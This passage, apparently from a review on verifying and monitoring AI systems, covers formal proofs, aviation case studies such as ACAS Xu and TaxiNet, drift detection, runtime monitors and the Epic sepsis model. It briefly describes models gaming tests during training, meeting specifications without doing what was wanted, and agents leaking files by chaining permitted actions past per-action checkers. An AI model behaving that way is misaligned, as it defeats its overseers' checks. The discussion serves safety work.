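*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more modest approach. It tries to certify that GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, will choose the same next token after tiny changes to the lists of numbers that represent the text. The method encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, but it estimates part of the bound from samples and multiplies that part by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 texts for changes of up to 0.002, but some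 of those certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the errors but reduced the share of texts certified to 40%.

This is not yet a proof, because part of it relies on sampling. Finding no errors in 50 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The property is also far from anything a user needs, since it concerns one token and changes too small to turn one word into another.

Compact proofs aim at a more useful property, a model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list. A computer can test such a model on all 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 such numbers, too many to test, so a proof has to use some understanding of how the model finds the answer.

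*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a model into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The better the explanation fits the model, the higher the guaranteed accuracy and the less computation the proof needs. A proof can therefore also test whether researchers have understood a model.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call "structureless errors". An explanation never fits a model perfectly, and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation misses. These worst-case errors add up across steps until the proof guarantees very little. The researchers suggest estimating typical errors instead, which might work on larger models but would no longer give a proof. No one has yet proved a broad safety property, such as never helping with a cyberattack, for any language model that people use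 in their work.

### Proofs about the software around it

Engineers can avoid these difficulties by proving properties of the program that carries out a model's decisions. For example, they might prove that an agent cannot make a payment above £100 without a person's approval. The proof concerns a short piece of ordinary code, and it holds however the model behaves.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to robots. It calculates which positions a robot could reach under a language model's instructions, treating the language model and robot as one physical system. The method is meant to work without a precise model of the robot, since such models often fail to match how real robots move. This answers part of Dickson's objection, but only for movement, since a robot that never hits anyone can still bring a patient the wrong medicine.

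*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents, reports a serious weakness in checks on single actions. In one study, a checker intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but this did not lead to agents completing their tasks safely. Two later benchmarks found a similar gap. This can happen because actions that are safe individually can be unsafe in sequence. In the tank example, a safe action always leaves the tank in a state from which another safe action exists, so checking each action is enough to keep the whole sequence safe. Office work rarely has this structure. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, yet leak the file by doing one after the other. An agent may also be unable to finish the task once the checker has blocked a step.

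Each method in the survey has limits. Model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, becomes impractical when there are too many states. Static analysis works on fixed workflows that engineers write in advance, but agents often plan as they go. Theorem proving gives the highest assurance, but only for agents that act by writing code. Using another language model as the checker works at any scale but provides no guarantees.

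A system with a correct proof can also fail because of its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. In one such attack, repeatedly reading some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring cells.

### Proofs about code that AI writes

The strongest recent progress is in proving that a program written by an AI does what its specification requires. Even a complicated program is a fixed piece of ordinary code, and engineers have verified such code for decades. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, who directs a programme of that name at the UK research agency ARIA, cites an American project in which seL4, the verified core of an operating system, withstood prolonged attacks by a red team, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. The drawback was that the work of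 proving grew steeply with the size of the program.

Much of that work consists of finding intermediate statements. For example, to prove that a loop adds up a list correctly, someone has to supply the fact that after *k* rounds the total equals the sum of the first *k* numbers. Facts like this are easy to check but can be hard to find in a large program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the task suits language models because the proof checker rejects any guess that doesn't work, so a model can guess freely. The paper also says that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that it is increasingly routine for researchers in the field to write their results in a computer-checkable form.

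In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues still described proofs about even fairly simple software as a very heavy burden requiring highly specialised labour. AI replaces much of that labour with computing, which is itself expensive, and the benefit depends heavily on having the best models.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) measured this on 103 correct programs and 103 faulty ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about one in 12 of the system's claims was wrong (92% precision), and it correctly settled 57% of the cases (its recall). The other three models did so much worse that the researchers considered only GPT-5.6 Sol useful for the task. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

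The 8% of claims that were wrong got through even though a checker examines every proof, because the checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the AI has mistranslated the program or its purpose, a valid proof can support a false claim about the real program.

Proof has another advantage when developers train the next generation of models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass those tests and nothing more. A proof has to cover every case, so it is much harder to cheat, but the model may still find a program that meets the specification without doing what anyone wanted.

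### Does the bottleneck move to the specification?

For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but real specifications run to many pages, which makes omissions harder to notice.

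AI is less reliable at writing specifications than at finding proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports results for translating ordinary language into LTL, a logic for stating what must always or eventually happen. More than 90% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 44% to 86% had the right meaning, depending on how the researchers handled ambiguity. For PDDL, a language for planning problems, 96% were valid but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. If a system has 20 requirements and each translation independently has an 86% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 5%.

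For ordinary software, then, the bottleneck does seem to be moving to the specification. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will rely on the specifications and assumptions, and will need to read those most carefully. Finding proofs still limits what can be done with large programs, as the 57% shows, but this limit is easing faster than the others.

The bottleneck in formally verifying general-purpose models is still specification. As in 2019, nobody can write a requirement such as "give no harmful advice" as a formula, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the problem.

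Engineers can reduce the problem in several ways. Collins Aerospace (2026), an aircraft-systems company, proposes having language models write higher-level descriptions instead of code, such as models of a system's architecture, because people can inspect these more easily. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so that a person can decide which answer is right in a concrete case. Engineers can also introduce deliberate faults into a correct program and check whether the specification still accepts it. The empty-list program would expose the weak sorting specification in this way.

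These checks are forms of testing applied to the specification. Someone independent needs to do them, for the same reason that Ashmore and colleagues wanted a fresh look at the requirements. If a single AI agent writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three, and the proof checker will not detect it.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

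Safeguarded AI is the largest practical attempt at the guaranteed-safe approach. It has £59 million in funding, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

ARIA has since changed most of the plan. In November 2025 it stopped a project to train specialised AI for the work, because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to learn the skills anyway. The £18 million went to software tools that will let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue. The team on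 one of these interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Ammann has replaced him as director.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, which red teams will then test. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page gave 31 October 2026 as the closing date for one batch of proposals. Dalrymple suggested that the first product be a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

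The programme has moved from proving that AI acts safely in the world to proving that software is secure. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of cyberattacks, though critics could take it as a concession. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which matters to Hatfield-Dodds's argument about agents. Without such an agreement, a gatekeeper protects only the systems whose owners choose to install one.

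Ammann also lists the problem Dickson raised of how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them and not to another version. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company show that the proof and system match without revealing its secrets, but they need further work at this scale. Even with a matching proof, attacks it doesn't cover remain possible, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* states that defenders will still need several layers of protection against them.

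## Aviation cases where both methods met one system

Aviation researchers have tried both testing and formal verification on small networks with a single task. These networks allow a better comparison of the two methods than language models do, because proofs about language models are still too limited to compare with tests of the same models. Three notable cases are a system that steers drones away from other aircraft, a predictor of how long a bearing will last, and a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway.

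### The collision-avoidance networks, one at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it either advises a turn (left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second) or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues studied an experimental replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

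Earlier assessments relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because a network can still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
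| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, broken in 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
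| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |

The checks produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five gave no answer. Those that finished took about ten days of computing, and property 6 alone took 50 hours. Property 2 failed 35 times because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers accepted these failures.

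Testing and formal verification gave the same result on property 8. Verification took 11 hours to find a counterexample, which confirmed a difference between the network and the original table that engineers had already seen in simulations. They planned to remove this difference by retraining the network.

Engineers would then have to repeat the proofs, so speed matters. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a tool that was up to 5,000 times faster than Reluplex on these networks. It also reports that a rounding bug had made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe networks. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Bak, Tran and colleagues checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, and each of the 180 checks took at most ten minutes on a laptop. By 2026, three competition tools could settle these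 180 checks and the six single-network properties within a limit of about two minutes each, so an engineer who retrains one of these networks can now repeat its proofs the same morning.

### The same networks in flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so proving all ten would not show that the two aircraft stay apart.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They made assumptions that favoured the system, including perfect sensors, instant compliance with all advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

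They first changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before it passes them to a network. This leaves a finite number of cases. Their program then works backwards:

1. It divides all possible collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million of them in the first attempt.
2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, for each piece of advice that might have been in force.
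3. It runs the networks on those earlier positions and keeps only the ones where a network really would have given that advice.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no earlier positions remain, in which case the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is the limit of the system's range, so the program has found a flight that starts normally and ends in a collision.

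The program only has to run the networks, so it works on networks of any size or type. It is the exception to Dijkstra's rule, because testing every possible input amounts to a proof. Exhaustive testing is practical here because the networks have five inputs. A camera image would create far too many cases.

The first attempt found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the flight on the original networks, without rounding, reproduced it. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the two still collided. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder coming up behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The aircraft had hardly moved,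 but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other. This jump gives an engineer a probable cause to investigate, which a counterexample made of altered pixels seldom does.

Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only after restricting the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Because of the speed restriction, it covers few real drones. It also doesn't apply to the original networks unless the manufacturer builds the rounding into the product.

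They then compared their method with testing by simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, spread evenly over the whole operating range. When the aircraft flew at the same height, batches contained about 17 collisions on average, so testing alone would have revealed the danger. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain no collision. By the rule for a clean record, such a batch shows that fewer than about two encounters in a million end in a collision. This is correct, but an engineer could easily take it to mean that the networks are safe.

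Random tests also understated the speeds at which a drone could collide. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

However, the backward search doesn't show how often these collisions would happen. Engineers need simulations that reflect how aircraft really fly to estimate that. Earlier simulations of this kind, which included sensor noise, put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. That figure is more useful for judging risk, but it doesn't separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the networks. Assessors usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well even if it causes some new collisions.

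Favourable assumptions, such as an intruder that flies straight, also matter. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million random simulations of each of several scenarios. Over the full operating range, collisions were about 50 times as frequent, or more, when the intruder kept turning as when it flew straight. They thought the tools of the time could not prove the unrounded system safe over this range.

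*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) includes a case study of a controller that performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail. The researchers found this only by attempting a proof.

### The Collins Aerospace life predictor

Collins Aerospace has a network that uses sensor readings from several successive moments to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff can use the estimate to replace the bearing when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. An estimate that is too low wastes money, and one that is too high may leave a worn bearing in service.

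Collins studied the network with EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, in a project called ForMuLA. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the final report of April 2023 demonstrated formal methods and supporting statistical techniques for data quality and for the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

Requirements on stability and intended behaviour are fairly easy to write as formulas here. Let *x* be a set of readings and *L*(*x*) the estimated life. An engineer might require that sensor errors of up to ε change the estimate by no more than δ:

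|*L*(*x*′) − *L*(*x*)| ≤ δ whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

To specify intended behaviour, the engineer might require that the estimate stays within an expected range for given readings, or that it never rises when an indicator of wear rises and everything else stays the same.

Meeting these requirements doesn't make the estimate right. A network that always answered "500 hours" would be stable, and its estimate would never rise with wear. Nobody knows a bearing's remaining life until it fails, so the engineers have to measure accuracy by testing the network on records of bearings that have already failed. A proof about the network can't establish whether those records represent the bearings now in service.

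The networks are also small. Ladner and colleagues describe three versions that Collins supplied to the proof competition, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The competition sets 62 properties for them, with an average time limit of just under six minutes. EASA concluded from the project that formal methods can support several of its main certification objectives for machine learning, but that the tools need to handle larger models. The application also left room to catch errors, since ground staff use the estimate and have time to inspect the part themselves.

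### TaxiNet and the problem of possible images

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft taxi down a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

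A team at Berkeley tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave them the network without describing its training images, so they did not know where to expect weaknesses. An automated search over conditions such as the time of day and the weather found cases where the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining removed several of these faults. The team also added a tyre mark to the runway, but this made almost no difference.

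To prove the same requirement, researchers have to define which images the camera could produce. A limit on pixel changes around one photograph is no use, because the view changes completely as the aircraft moves. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) solves this by training a second network to generate runway images. The generator *G* takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline *p*, its heading error θ, and two further numbers *z* that represent everything else that can alter the view. The researchers join it to the image-reading network *F* and study

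*F*(*G*(*p*, θ, *z*)).

A proof tool can bound the output of this combined network more easily than that of the image-reading network alone, because it has four inputs instead of 128. The researchers divided the starting positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They then calculated where the aircraft could go from each cell, in much the same way as for other controllers.

The proof covers all the images that the generator can produce, and no others. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two simplifications that made it possible. The researchers shrank the colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. The proof therefore applies to a much smaller network than the one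 tested in the simulator, and the images come from an imitation of a model of the camera. Two numbers also have to represent all the variation in clouds, shadows and worn paint, which seems too few.

Researchers can at least test the generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes giving the image-reading network both generated images and real ones held back from training, then comparing the median and middle half of its position estimates for each set. This is a fair measure of ordinary images, but it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates, which are likely to contain the errors that would steer an aircraft off the pavement.

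### Trade-offs between the methods

| | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | A sample, such as 1.5 million simulated encounters | Every input in a defined set, such as all encounters within a given range of speeds |
| Kinds of requirement | Anything that someone can judge after a run, including the accuracy of a life estimate | Only requirements that engineers can write as formulas, such as limits on an output |
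| System size | Full-size images and complete aircraft simulations | 300 ReLUs for ACAS Xu, up to 262,000 parameters for the life predictor, images of 128 pixels for TaxiNet |
| Realism | Can include sensor noise, weather and turning intruders | Usually needs simplifications, such as perfect sensors or generated images |
| Cost | Low for each run, but very high in total if failures are rare | From seconds to days for each check, sometimes without an answer, plus expert time to write the property |
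| What a failure tells the engineer | How often failures occur, if the sample matches real use | That a failure is possible, with an example, but not how likely it is |
| What the engineer must assume | The sample and any simulator resemble real use | The property, the set of inputs and the model of the surroundings are right, and the tool is sound |

Engineers can loosen some of these limits, but usually only by accepting others. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, which used a method that can allow for sensor error and pilot delay. The proof covered only one speed for each aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time. With their own method, Bak and Tran proved the same case for the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute, but only for the rounded system and without sensor error or delay.

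The ACAS Xu case also suggests starting with simulation, which is the quickest way to find common faults, and attempting a proof only once simulation stops finding them. Proof is then most valuable for conditions that simulation rarely reaches. Testers should then check any assumption behind the proof, such as that an intruder flies straight.

### How certifiers combine the two

Aviation and defence authorities generally treat proof as an addition to testing. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, and how quickly developers change the system, all of which make it hard to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends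 formal methods as a complement to physical testing. It also recommends involving testers from the start of development, partly so that they can object to untestable requirements. This first edition leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later ones.

In civil aviation, EASA began with general guidance. It published plans for AI in 2020 and 2023 and set out to define acceptable evidence before it approved the first applications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual applications and agree the evidence with each applicant. EASA's approach makes the requirements clearer in advance, while the FAA's is less likely to produce rules that no product can meet.

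In May 2022, before ForMuLA's final report, EASA launched MLEAP, a two-year research project that later drew on ForMuLA's results. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists ACAS Xu as one of the project's three cases, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and camera inspection for maintenance. MLEAP's final report, as EASA describes it, covers whether the data are representative, whether a model's performance carries over to new inputs, and whether the model is robust. Proof can help most with robustness. The other two are largely statistical questions, so a manufacturer that relied on proof alone would not address much of EASA's guidance.

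The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been working on a joint standard for aircraft products that use machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). It was still a draft in mid-2025. The planned first edition covers models that finish training before approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. A manufacturer that retrains an approved model on the ground would still have to show which of the old tests and proofs apply to the new version. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, repeating all the tests and proofs may be easier.

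## Validation after release

An approved network can become unreliable even if nobody retrains it, because the evidence for approving it depends on its inputs, its use and the people around it staying much the same.

### What makes earlier evidence lapse

Four kinds of change can undermine an earlier assessment, and they affect tests and proofs differently.

| Change | Example | Earlier test results | Earlier proofs |
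|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A hospital buys new X-ray scanners | Apply to images from the old scanners | Still true, but may not cover the new images |
| New version | The developer retrains the model | Apply to the old version | Apply to the old version |
| New use | Doctors use a tool for adults on children | Cover the wrong patients | Still true, but the property may be the wrong one |
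| People adapt | Doctors order more blood tests because of the model's alerts | Reflect how doctors behaved before | Still true of the network, but not of a wider system if the proof assumed the old behaviour |

Distribution shift takes several forms. *MAGDiff* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same, as when a car encounters more snow. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, as when more patients have pneumonia in winter. The right answer for the same input can also change. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, some patient records will get a different label than the same records would have before. Nobody can detect that change from the inputs alone.

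The most direct check on a released system is to keep measuring its errors on new cases. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the right answers often arrive late or never, so engineers commonly watch for changes in the inputs instead. They also distinguish two causes of these changes that can look the same in the data. The population may have changed, or the software that prepares the data may have developed a fault, for example if a laboratory starts reporting results in different units. Retraining may help if the population has changed, but a software fault needs to be repaired.

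### One statistical test, worked through

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements. Suppose engineers record the average brightness of each of 200 photographs from a road-sign classifier's original test set and 200 from its first week of winter driving. For each brightness level, they calculate the share of each set at or below that level.

| Brightness at or below | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
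|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Winter photographs | 20% | 48% | 72% | 94% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 18 | 12 | 4 |

The test uses only the largest gap at any level,

*D* = max |*F*₁(*z*) − *F*₂(*z*)|,

where *F*₁(*z*) and *F*₂(*z*) are the shares of each set at or below *z*. Suppose the largest gap is the 18 points at a brightness of 100, so *D* = 0.18. If both sets came from the same distribution, with *n* photographs in each, *D* would exceed

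1.36 × √(2/*n*)

only about 5% of the time. For *n* = 200 the limit is 0.136, so the engineers conclude that the brightness has shifted. With 50 photographs in each set the limit would be 0.27, and the same gap could easily be chance. The limit does not depend on the shape of the original distribution, as *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, so the same formula works for temperatures or blood pressures.

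Repeating the test causes false alarms. A team that runs it every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sequential test that controls the overall chance of a false alarm, even when engineers check the result after every new batch. It monitors the model's estimated error, so it does not respond to harmless shifts.

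### Why detection is slow for images and text

Most classical tests of this kind handle one number at a time, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection. A 30-by-30-pixel colour image has 2,700 numbers. Engineers can test each one separately, but at the 5% level they would expect 135 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 images in each set, the gap for a single pixel value must then be at least about 24 points to be significant, so the test would miss an 18-point gap.

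In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing an image to fewer numbers before testing whether the data has changed. They altered images of handwritten digits and everyday objects in known ways, then counted how often each method detected the change. The best method overall was to test the classifier's own output scores. For a classifier of 43 types of road sign, this takes 43 tests instead of the 2,700 needed to test every number in the image.

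| Size of the shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find. Even with 10,000 images, the method detected them only 66% of the time.

Results from hospital data are similar. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, but late. A separate experiment artificially raised the proportion of male patients. With 500 images, the detector never found a significant change, and with 4,000 it found one only when the increase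 reached 40%. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

Text is harder still, because engineers first have to turn each message into a list of numbers, usually with another model, and can detect only the changes that those numbers preserve. Users' topics also change with the news, so many real shifts will be harmless. But a new trick for making a chatbot misbehave might appear in only one request in 100,000, far too few to noticeably change an average.

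An alarm also doesn't show that the model has got worse. In the COVID-19 data, the model's overall accuracy score barely moved. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made six artificial changes to a chest X-ray model's internal activity that left its outputs unchanged. A monitor of the internal activity raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images instead, the change in the model's average output probability was the best predictor of their main measure of harm. An alarm is therefore best used as a reason to label a few hundred recent cases and measure the error rate.

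*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead proposes measuring disagreement between plausible versions of the model. More disagreement on new inputs than on familiar ones suggests that the training data no longer determine the answer. This method can't catch an error that all the versions share.

### Runtime monitors and the Simplex arrangement

A shift test evaluates a batch of inputs over days or weeks. A runtime monitor must assess the current situation, often within milliseconds, and trigger a safe fallback if something is wrong. The gatekeeper on the water tank is a small example of an older design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software safely. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a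 monitor that switches control between them. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as a related case because its sophisticated flight controller has a simpler backup based on the older 747.

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller only brakes. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* the distance to the obstacle, *a* the greatest acceleration the network can command, *b* the braking rate and *T* the time between checks. The monitor leaves the network in charge for another interval only if

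*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*.

The first two terms add up to the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and a check every tenth of a second, the total is about 36 metres. If the obstacle is closer than that, the monitor applies the brakes.

The proof has two steps. First, the car starts with room to stop. Second, whenever the monitor leaves the network in control, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the network does. So the car never hits the obstacle. Like the proof for the water tank, this one still holds after the network is retrained, but it doesn't show that the network drives well.

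The proof also depends on physical assumptions. On a wet road where *b* is only 3, the car needs 70 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road would brake too late. If engineers always assume the worst road, the monitor will brake unnecessarily, which is the trade-off Ashmore and colleagues listed as an open problem.

Radar can measure the distance *d* fairly simply, but much of the advantage is lost if the monitor needs a neural network to find the obstacle. The design also needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. A chatbot can refuse or pass the conversation to a person, but that may not help a user in an emergency.

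The idea has a good record where the danger is easy to measure. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground, pulls up at the last moment and then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. It overrides human pilots rather than a neural network, but the monitor's task is the same.

### The Epic sepsis model

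Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals want software that predicts it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In an outside evaluation published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

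*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from other evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. In at least one place, then, the model did worse than guessing. One probable cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order comes too late to be of much use.

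In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The researchers ran the old version silently alongside it to compare both on the same patients.

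| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alert level set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The evaluation left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

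By August 2025, months before this first large outside evaluation appeared, 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The study also shows how people's reactions to a model can distort its evaluation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the order itself can make the alert count as correct. An alert may also count as a false alarm because early treatment prevented the sepsis. Developers who retrained the model on such records would be training it not to flag patients like those it had helped. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which is some reassurance, but they did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

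### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest published safety record. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted for the kinds of street the taxis use and for unreported minor injuries. The taxis' rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85% lower, but there were so few of these crashes that the plausible reduction ranged from about 40% to 99%. By September 2025, the taxis had driven 127 million miles, and the reduction was about 90%.

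Waymo's staff did the study, but American law requires companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the count. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have generated. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the taxis injure fewer people.

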